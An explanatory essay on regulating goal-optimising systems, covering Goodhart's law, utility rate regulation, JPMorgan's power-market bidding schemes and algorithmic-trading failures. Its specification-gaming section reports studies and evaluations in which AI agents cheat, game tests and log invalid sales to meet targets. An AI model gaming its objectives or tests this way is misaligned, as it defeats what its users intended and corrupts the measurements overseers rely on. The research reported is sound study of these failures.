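# How far law and institutions can adapt to AI systems that optimise for goals

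## What an optimising system is, and what regulation assumes

An optimising system is a deployed computer system that chooses its own means to a set objective. Trading programs, pricing software, recommendation feeds and driverless cars fit this definition to varying degrees. So do AI agents, which usually run on a language model and pursue a user's goal by planning and by acting through software tools. A traffic light on a timer does not fit, because it follows fixed steps that an engineer can list in advance.

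When legislators wrote most of the rules that now cover optimising systems, they had in mind either machines like traffic lights or people, who can usually foresee what they are about to do and stop themselves. Regulators have since had to apply those rules to systems that are neither, and in some cases to write new ones.

An optimisation process is any procedure that searches among possible actions or designs for the ones that score highest on some measure. The objective is the measure that a developer builds or trains the system to raise, or that a user tells it to raise. What people want is often hard to measure, so the objective tends to be a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as watch time for a viewer's satisfaction. Much of the trouble starts when a higher score on the proxy no longer means more of what people want.

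### Where the optimisation happens

Almost every modern AI system is the product of an optimisation process. Training adjusts a neural network's internal parameters, step by step, so that its outputs score better on some measure. The finished network may not itself search for anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does not meet this definition, because its designer searched for a shape that keeps water in but the cap itself does no searching. Image classifiers generally don't meet it either. Training shaped them to make few errors, and in use they simply turn pictures into labels. A route planner that compares thousands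 of routes before picking one does search while in use.

This definition identifies an optimiser by its internal structure, which is awkward for a regulator who mostly sees behaviour. For most legal purposes, it is enough to ask whether the system chooses its own means to a set objective. The stricter definition still matters for testing, because a trained system that searches may have acquired a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, an agent that aims for doors behaves the same as one that aims for red things, so neither training nor a safety test that uses the same mazes can distinguish them. The difference appears only when the agent encounters blue doors and red furniture.

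A company can also optimise, since it looks for profitable actions with or without sophisticated software. When an analyst tests a thousand prices in a spreadsheet and charges the most profitable one, the analyst is optimising and the spreadsheet is a tool. Such cases are familiar in existing law because a person chose the action and can be asked why. In practice, the firm and its software often both optimise. A retailer may try several pricing programs and keep the one that earns most. The firm then searches among programs while each program searches among prices, and nobody at the firm picks a particular price.

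### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, proposed that a pattern found in past data will usually break down once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that now go by his name. The simplest can occur even when everyone acts in good faith and the measurement is unbiased, as a short calculation can show.

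Suppose a system must choose among 10 options. Each has a true value, which the system cannot see, and a measurement error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system sees only their sum and picks the option with the highest score. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because value and error have the same spread, each makes up half of the winning score on average, or about 1.1.

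With 1,000 options, the highest standard draw averages 3.24 and the winning score about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error. The wider search has raised the true value of the pick from 1.1 to 2.3, but it has also doubled the overstatement. The harder the system searches, the more wrong it is to treat the score as the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

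That favourable result depends on large errors being rare. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a measurement fault that adds 50 points to its score. A search of 10 options will include a faulty one about 1% of the time, while a search of 1,000 will include at least one 63% of the time. When that happens, a faulty option wins almost regardless of its true value. The wider search now yields an average true value of about 1.0, slightly less than the narrower one, even though its average score rises above 30.

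In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind for errors that are independent of true value and "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. If true values have sufficiently thinner tails, then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass it falls back to the average for all options. If the errors are independent but thin-tailed, and true value has no ceiling, the average true value of the passing options keeps rising. They examined two open-source reward models (the learned scoring systems that developers use to train language models) and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they also think that independence probably fails in practice, and that can matter as much as the tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's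 law* (2025) gives an example where the error depends on the goal, and the goal is at its lowest exactly where the proxy is at its highest. For errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives conditions under which the measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal, so that it is better to stop maximising early.

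Measures fail in other ways too. Selection can push a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Someone can raise the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. And when a regulator rewards a measure, the people being regulated can game that measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to kill. This last failure bears most directly on law, because any rule that depends on a measured quantity creates a new proxy that a firm or its software can optimise against.

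### Specification gaming

Computer scientists call the same problem in machines specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle the same blocks endlessly instead of finishing the race. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found these solutions, so designers have to word objectives more carefully as algorithms improve. Regulators presumably have to do the same with their written standards.

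These are toys, but language models do similar things in office work. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by unintended means. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) that taught them to reason at length. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. This before-and-after comparison is fairly good evidence that the training itself contributes to gaming.

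Newer agents still cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents hard assignments and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. For instance, an agent that had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken could find a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar line to the instructions often lowered the rate but did not reliably prevent cheating. I would not read these percentages as frequencies in ordinary work, where nobody plants opportunities to cheat. The rates can also depend on wording, since changing one sentence in the chess task made the rate fall sharply.

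Gaming also distorts the measurements regulators would want to rely on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The test estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

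### What the regulator must know

Regulation works by generalising. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that regulation assumes a fairly stable class of regulated things, whose problems have reasonably well-understood causes. Those who write detailed rules must also know which actions or outcomes are right. The main regulatory instruments differ a good deal in how much knowledge or control they require.

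| Instrument | How it works | What the regulator must know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nobody may sell or use the system until an authority, or a body it recognises, has accepted it. | What acceptable performance looks like, and whether test results will hold in use |
| Operating limit | The rule bounds what the system may do in use, whatever its objective, such as a maximum order size or a permitted area. | Which quantity to bound, and a point at which someone can enforce the bound |
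| Conduct rule | The law forbids or requires a kind of behaviour, such as market manipulation. | What the behaviour looks like, and often what somebody intended |
| Disclosure and audit | The firm hands over information and outsiders check it. | Which facts reveal the risk, and whether the firm's account is true |
| Incident reporting | The firm notifies an authority after certain events. | Which events count, and how anyone would notice them |
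| Recall | The firm withdraws or repairs a product already in use. | Where the copies are, and what change would cure the fault |
| Liability | Whoever is responsible pays for the harm afterwards. | Who caused the harm, and who could have foreseen or prevented it |
| Price regulation | An authority sets or caps what a firm may charge. | The firm's costs, and what it might cut to protect its profit |
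| Prohibition | The law bans a system or a use outright. | A definition that catches the right things, and a way to detect them |

Operating limits require the least insight into the system, since a cap on order size works the same way whatever goal the trading program pursues, while prior approval requires a great deal. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI and finds difficulties with all four. Licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluation before sale, and establishing these would take months if not years, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. Licensing could also entrench the few companies able to afford the process.

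For AI with many uses, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt even performance standards and liability, which normally leave firms some freedom, because authorities would struggle to monitor and enforce them. They prefer management-based regulation, under which a firm must run its own system for finding and controlling risks. Their argument is mainly about the variety of AI's uses, and they accept that an AI-assisted brake can take the same test as any other brake. Optimisation raises a separate difficulty, as one of their examples shows. If a law bans race as an input to a model, the model may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, because they correlate with race and the objective has not changed. This difficulty arises even if optimisers can follow some norms, which some writers deny.

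### Adaptation

A regulator who cannot specify the right behaviour in advance may still be able to reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It describes a causal chain in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and wider consequences result. Limits on which systems companies develop, or on who can access them, act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the rest, much as a flood wall reduces the damage from a warmer climate without reducing emissions.

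The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can *avoid* the attack by making its staff's contact details hard to find. It can *defend* by training staff and requiring a second employee's approval for access to sensitive files, so that the emails arrive but fail. It can *remedy* a successful theft by having planted false documents among the real ones. The same categories apply to the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Avoidance means restricting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, defence means requiring human review and audits, and remedy means removing AI decision-makers that do harm.

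Bernardi and colleagues classify penalties as avoidance because their main effect is to deter, even though courts impose them after the event. But a fine for what an optimising system does falls on its owner, and it changes the system's behaviour only if the owner rewrites the objective, adds a limit or switches the system off.

The case for adaptation rests partly on the falling cost of building AI systems. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build a given capability, controls on development have to reach ever smaller actors. Such controls also block good uses as well as harmful ones, and users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards cheaply. But adaptation takes time. Governments took decades to act on smoking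 after its dangers were widely understood, and some harms may be irreversible before any response is ready. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adaptation as a complement to controls on development and spread. They also recommend staged release, which limits spread, to allow time for adaptation.

Adaptation is a cycle of three steps: identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, then putting the chosen responses in place and measuring whether they work. Resilience, in this account, is a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to measure that capacity through indicators, which are also proxies.

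The measuring step matters more here than it does for the climate, because an optimising system, or its owner on its behalf, may look for a way round a rule, while a rising sea does not look for a way round a flood wall. To judge a rule in a particular case, one has to know what the system or its owner was optimising, which rule applied, how the system or its owner responded, and what then had to change.

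## Electricity: companies that optimise against the rules

Electric utilities were optimising against their regulators long before they had computers. A local electricity network is usually a natural monopoly, meaning that one set of wires serves an area more cheaply than two. In 1907, American states began giving commissions the power to set electricity prices. A privately owned utility regulated this way looks for whatever earns it the most under the commission's formula.

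### The Averch–Johnson effect

Traditional American regulation lets a utility recover its running costs and earn a "fair" percentage return on its invested capital. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) worked out how a profit-maximising monopoly behaves under this rule.

Let R be the firm's yearly revenue, K its capital and L its labour (fuel can be treated in the same way), with w the wage. Investors require a return of r on each dollar of capital. The regulator caps the return at s, which is higher than r, so R − wL may not exceed sK. The firm maximises its profit, R − wL − rK, subject to that cap. The multiplier on the cap, λ, measures how much profit would rise if the regulator let the firm keep one more dollar, and it lies between 0 and 1 when the cap binds. At the maximum, the revenue from one more dollar of capital, called its marginal revenue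 product, satisfies (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs. Rearranging gives

R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

An unregulated firm stops investing when R_K falls to r. The regulated firm keeps investing past that point because the second term is positive. For labour, the same steps give R_L = w, as for an unregulated firm, so the cap distorts only the choice of capital.

Suppose that r is 8%, s is 10%, and demand is such that the utility could earn the sums in the second column below.

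| Plant | Most the utility could earn after running costs | Cap at 10% | Cost of capital at 8% | Profit under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $330 million | $300 million | $240 million | $60 million |
| $4 billion | $400 million | $400 million | $320 million | $80 million |
| $5 billion | $450 million | $500 million | $400 million | $50 million |

Without regulation, the utility would build $3 billion of plant and make $90 million. Under the cap, each extra $100 million of plant raises permitted earnings by $10 million a year and costs $8 million, so the utility gains $2 million a year. It keeps building until customers will no longer pay enough for it to reach the cap, which happens at $4 billion. By then, another dollar of plant costs 8 cents a year but brings in only 6 cents of revenue, while another 8 cents spent on labour brings in 8 cents. The utility could therefore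 produce the same electricity more cheaply with less plant and more labour.

A stricter cap makes the overbuilding worse. At 9%, the same utility would build $5 billion of plant, because it needs more capital to justify each dollar of profit. If the regulator sets the allowed return (s) equal to the cost of capital (r), the firm earns nothing extra whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep costs down.

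Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss. Suppose it builds $100 million of plant in a second market, where it earns 7% and capital costs 8%. The plant loses $1 million a year. But if the regulator applies a single 10% cap on returns to the whole company, the plant raises permitted earnings by $10 million, and the company can raise prices in its main business to collect the $3 million that the plant doesn't earn. Rivals in the second market may fail even if their costs are lower.

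The evidence for overbuilding is mixed. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four 1970s studies of electric utilities that found too much capital, but not all later tests did. One reason to doubt the effect is that commissions do not enforce a return continuously. The economist Paul Joskow argued that they mostly react to requests for higher prices, so a utility that cuts its costs between reviews can keep the savings. The effect also does not show that customers would be better off without regulation. In the example, the regulated utility builds more plant and makes less profit than the unregulated monopoly, and numerical simulations of the model generally find that regulation also lowers prices and raises output.

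Regulators who set price caps use the delay between reviews deliberately. When Britain privatised its telephone monopoly in 1984, the regulator let a basket of the company's prices rise each year by inflation minus 3%, whatever the company spent. Until the next review, a firm under such a cap keeps any savings and gains nothing from idle plant. However, it can save money by neglecting maintenance or customer service, so regulators added quality targets with penalties. The capital bias can also return at the review if the regulator bases the new cap on the firm's assets. Britain's energy regulator later tried to remove the bias by treating capital and running costs alike when it set network companies' allowances.

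### JPMorgan's bids

From the late 1990s, several American regions replaced regulated prices for power plants with daily auctions. A grid operator collects bids from the plants, and its software chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand. The software is itself an optimiser, and it uses the plants' bids as a proxy for the cost of electricity.

JPMorgan's energy trading unit held the rights to a group of old gas plants in California whose running costs were usually above the market price of electricity. The unit had rented two similar plants to gain experience, and they lost money for the first eight months of 2010, according to the federal energy regulator's settlement document, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013). That September, the unit's traders changed how they bid.

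California's rules allowed a plant to charge up to twice its estimated cost for running at its minimum output. For one of the two plants, this came to $8,199 an hour for 91 megawatts, or about $90 per megawatt-hour, when day-ahead market prices averaged $30 to $35. For output above the minimum, up to about 225 megawatts, the traders bid minus $30 per megawatt-hour, offering to pay the grid to take the power. Averaged over full output, the bid came to about $19 per megawatt-hour, so the software scheduled the plant because it appeared cheaper than the market price.

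On the day itself, the traders offered to buy back the extra output at slightly above the expected market price. The software often accepted and turned the plant down to its minimum. The grid operator then owed a "make-whole" payment, which tops up a plant's market revenue when that revenue is less than the plant's bid. The payment formula depended on how much of the scheduled extra output the plant had delivered. If it had delivered none, the formula largely left out the negative bids, and JPMorgan collected its full $90 as well as market revenue for the same power.

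On 22 September 2010, one plant lost $34,605 at market prices and received $159,987 in make-whole payments. Over six months, the two plants earned $21.9 million from the market and spent $29.5 million on fuel and operations. They also received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, which left a profit of $27 million before rent. An internal presentation called this a "new asset optimization strategy".

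### Closing loopholes and banning manipulation

In March 2011, the California grid operator asked FERC to approve a change to the payment rules. In April, the traders began exploiting a different weakness: the software planned one day at a time, and its schedules had to allow for the time plants need to reduce their output. The traders bid minus $30 for the last hours of one day, which got the plants scheduled at high output, and then $999 for the first two hours of the next. The plants could not shut down instantly at midnight, so the grid operator paid $999 per megawatt-hour for power worth about $12.

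FERC counted 12 such strategies in California and the Midwest, 10 of which JPMorgan began while investigators were already looking into its bidding. In one, the traders raised a Michigan plant's declared minimum running time from four hours to 20 after the plant had won a place in the next day's schedule. A human operator overrode the software and prevented a payment of about $2.5 million for power that would have taken $123,000 of gas to produce. The grid operators filed five requests to amend their rules. In four, they asked for the change to apply from the day of filing because they expected further abuse while FERC considered the request. JPMorgan bid according to its costs from July 2011 to February 2012, then resumed with new variants, two of which exploited 24-hour minimum running times.

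The formula itself was partly at fault. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes how the California operator found that the formula was overpaying certain plants and that certain bidding practices made the overpayments worse. The operator corrected the formula, recalculated past payments, and expected to recover $52 million.

FERC did not have to show that each strategy broke a specific market rule. After Enron's traders exploited California's market, Congress gave FERC broad powers against manipulation in 2005, and FERC adopted a rule modelled on the general ban on securities fraud. The rule covers any scheme or course of business that operates as a fraud in connection with electricity sales under FERC's authority, if the trader had the necessary state of mind. FERC defended this breadth by saying that "no list of prohibited activities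 could be all-inclusive". Its enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan's bids only appeared economic to the software and that the traders intended them to trigger payments far above market prices.

JPMorgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million, made up of a $285 million civil penalty and $125 million in repaid profits. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the operator's market monitoring with detecting the bids and helping to return $124 million to customers. JPMorgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court decided whether the bids amounted to fraud.

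Amending a formula stops a particular trick regardless of who or what is bidding, and nobody has to prove intent, but it does nothing about the next trick. A general ban covers tricks that no rule-writer foresaw, but only after investigators have found them and established the bidder's state of mind. In JPMorgan's case, investigators had internal spreadsheets, a presentation and an email from compliance staff. A learning program rewarded for daily profit might find the same bids by trial and error without leaving any such evidence. But FERC's rule also covers recklessness, so it might apply to a firm that noticed the odd payments and left the program running.

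FERC still relies on the general ban. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement* describes an order against American Efficient, a company FERC accused of collecting payments for energy-saving projects that did not reduce energy use. FERC proposed a $722 million penalty and repayment of more than $253 million.

### AI in the control room

Grid operators have used software to choose among plants for decades. They are now adding machine learning, mostly to forecast and advise. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that would give ERCOT's operators real-time recommendations. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning, which determines how new plants and large customers can join the grid. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid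 Burden* (2026) describes federal funding for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, and that this limits wider use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

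NERC sets the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, subject to FERC's approval in the United States. The standards require utilities to run the grid within set limits, staff control rooms with certified operators and manage changes to critical computer systems. These duties apply whatever software a utility uses. But HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a training vendor's article, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn or update frequently. If a utility must document each change to a critical system, that will be harder when the system keeps retraining itself.

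The newest standards concern AI's effect on the grid as an electricity customer and do not address AI that helps to run the grid. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory rules for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC's October draft covered loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Utility Dive, *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards*, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

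The most detailed advice on that subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It advises operators to:

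- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop
- set performance and safety thresholds below which control returns to non-AI systems
- log the AI's inputs and outputs, and test it away from live equipment first
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network
- keep up the manual skills needed to run the equipment without AI

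Most of these are operating limits or fallbacks, which need little insight into the AI. That is useful because CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial settings. Human review is a weaker protection when AI controls equipment directly, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU AI Act places binding duties on high-risk AI, which includes safety components in electricity supply.

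### AI companies as utilities

Some legal scholars want to apply utility law to the companies that supply AI. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate chipmaking, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Since new applications depend on the lower layers, a firm that controls one of those layers can overcharge its customers or favour its own products over theirs.

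Their first remedy is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress prohibited railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. A similar rule could keep cloud companies out of the model and application markets. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* also proposes this, and would consider barring large technology companies from owning energy companies. Structural separation appeals to regulators because they can check whether a company owns a prohibited business far more easily than they can check how it treats each customer.

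The alternative is a non-discrimination rule, which would let a cloud provider keep its own models but require it to serve every customer on equal terms at published, uniform prices. Narechania and Sitaraman think such rules could also cover chips, commercially available data and access to models. They accept that regulators would find them harder to enforce than separation, because someone has to detect the unequal treatment, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. They also suggest interoperability rules to make it easier to switch cloud providers, much as phone companies must let customers keep their numbers.

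Utility law sometimes goes further and sets prices directly, allowing a reasonable return on capital. Applying that formula to AI would bring back the Averch–Johnson problem. If the allowed return were two percentage points above the cost of capital, a company could earn an extra $200 million a year from each additional $10 billion of data centres, as long as the limit on its return was what held its profits down. A price cap would avoid this but would need a stable unit to price. A kilowatt-hour is the same product from year to year, but an AI company could keep its price per word the same and quietly supply a weaker model.

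Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI changes too fast for this kind of regulation. They argue that the products change quickly but the structure of the supply chain is fairly stable, and that delay gives the leading firms time to entrench themselves. They also doubt that freely available models will solve the problem, because those models still need chips and cloud services from the same few companies. But the model layer has proved easier to enter than their argument suggests. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman later described how the Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat the American leaders with a fraction of their resources. This weakens the case for treating models as a utility more than the case for treating cloud computing or chips as one.

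Chakravorti's *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* raises the possibility that regulation might also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. As with licensing, large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and a regulator that guarantees them a return has a reason to keep competitors out. Separation and open access carry less of this risk than licensing or price-setting, because they place most of the burden on the dominant firms.

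Utility rules would also do little to control what an optimising system does once a customer has it. A cloud company that treats every customer equally will run a manipulative trading program on the same terms as a hospital's scheduling software. A duty to serve everyone could make it harder to cut off a customer whose AI agent is causing harm, unless the law made an exception.

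## Automated trading: order limits, kill switches and market halts

Financial regulators have dealt for longer than most with optimising systems that act faster than anyone can supervise. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities regulator. Some trading programs look for profitable trades. Others, called execution programs, carry out an order that a person has already decided on, usually by splitting it into small pieces and choosing when to send each one. Execution programs were central to three costly failures in 2010, 2012 and 2022.

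### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The federal regulators for shares and futures, the SEC and the CFTC respectively, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings.

A mutual fund group wanted to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the same group had combined manual trading with programs that also accounted for price and time, and selling the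 first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, whose programs usually resell within seconds, and other intermediaries. As they passed contracts among themselves, volume rose, but no more people were willing to hold the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no lasting buyer has appeared. At the worst point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price fell 1.7%.

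In *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, CFTC chairman Gensler (2010) compared the order to a plane on "auto-pilot". But the order accounted for less than half of the selling by longer-term investors. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, while other longer-term investors sold about 45,000 net and longer-term buyers bought only 50,000. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit.

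At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. Nobody had switched off the selling program, which kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose.

By then the selling had spread from futures to individual shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares. Many market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programs that paused trading after sharp price moves. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges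 later cancelled them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. One of its programs split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The program did much less optimising than one that searches for profitable trades, and a fault in its code caused the failure.

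The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that activated Power Peg, but a technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers.

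When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

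Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no automatic control that could halt the program, so the orders continued until the firm stopped them.

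### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed that value into the field for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two British regulators' reports, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), describe what happened next.

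| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocks in the order-entry system stopped | $248 billion |
| Blocks in the execution system stopped | $7 billion |
| The execution program received | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during execution | $163 billion |
| The program sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

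The order-entry system produced 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The execution program targeted the day's volume-weighted average price by selling in small pieces in step with the market's trading. It executed the mistaken order correctly. Its slow pace limited the damage, since it had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled, 14 minutes after entering the order. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Regulators call the episode the Nordic flash crash, although the program sold shares in 13 countries. Citigroup lost $48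 million on the trades and paid fines of about £62 million.

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of Citigroup's mistaken order, but the staff responsible for monitoring it did much worse. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, first emailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it. A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked the whole order at the start. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had not.

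### The checks on an order

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), better known as RTS 6, sets out the details. The closest American equivalent is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges.

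Under RTS 6, firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Testing each part separately is not enough. Citigroup did that but did not test how an order would move from one system to the next. Installation needs checking too, and the SEC thought a second check of Knight's servers could have prevented the incident.

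Once a program is running, automatic pre-trade controls compare each order with preset limits before it leaves the firm. RTS 6's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* and ESMA's briefing describe the main ones:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes block orders for too much money or too many shares.
- Message limits cap the number of instructions a firm can send to an exchange.
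- Execution throttles stop a strategy that has repeated itself too many times.

The Market Access Rule also covers total exposure. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds. These thresholds apply to each customer and to the broker as a whole, so orders that are acceptable individually can together breach a threshold. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

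Limits also have to cover both the whole order (the parent) and the smaller orders it is split into (the children). Knight checked parent orders as they entered its program but did not compare them with the child orders coming out. ESMA now expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, each child order and the running total, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop.

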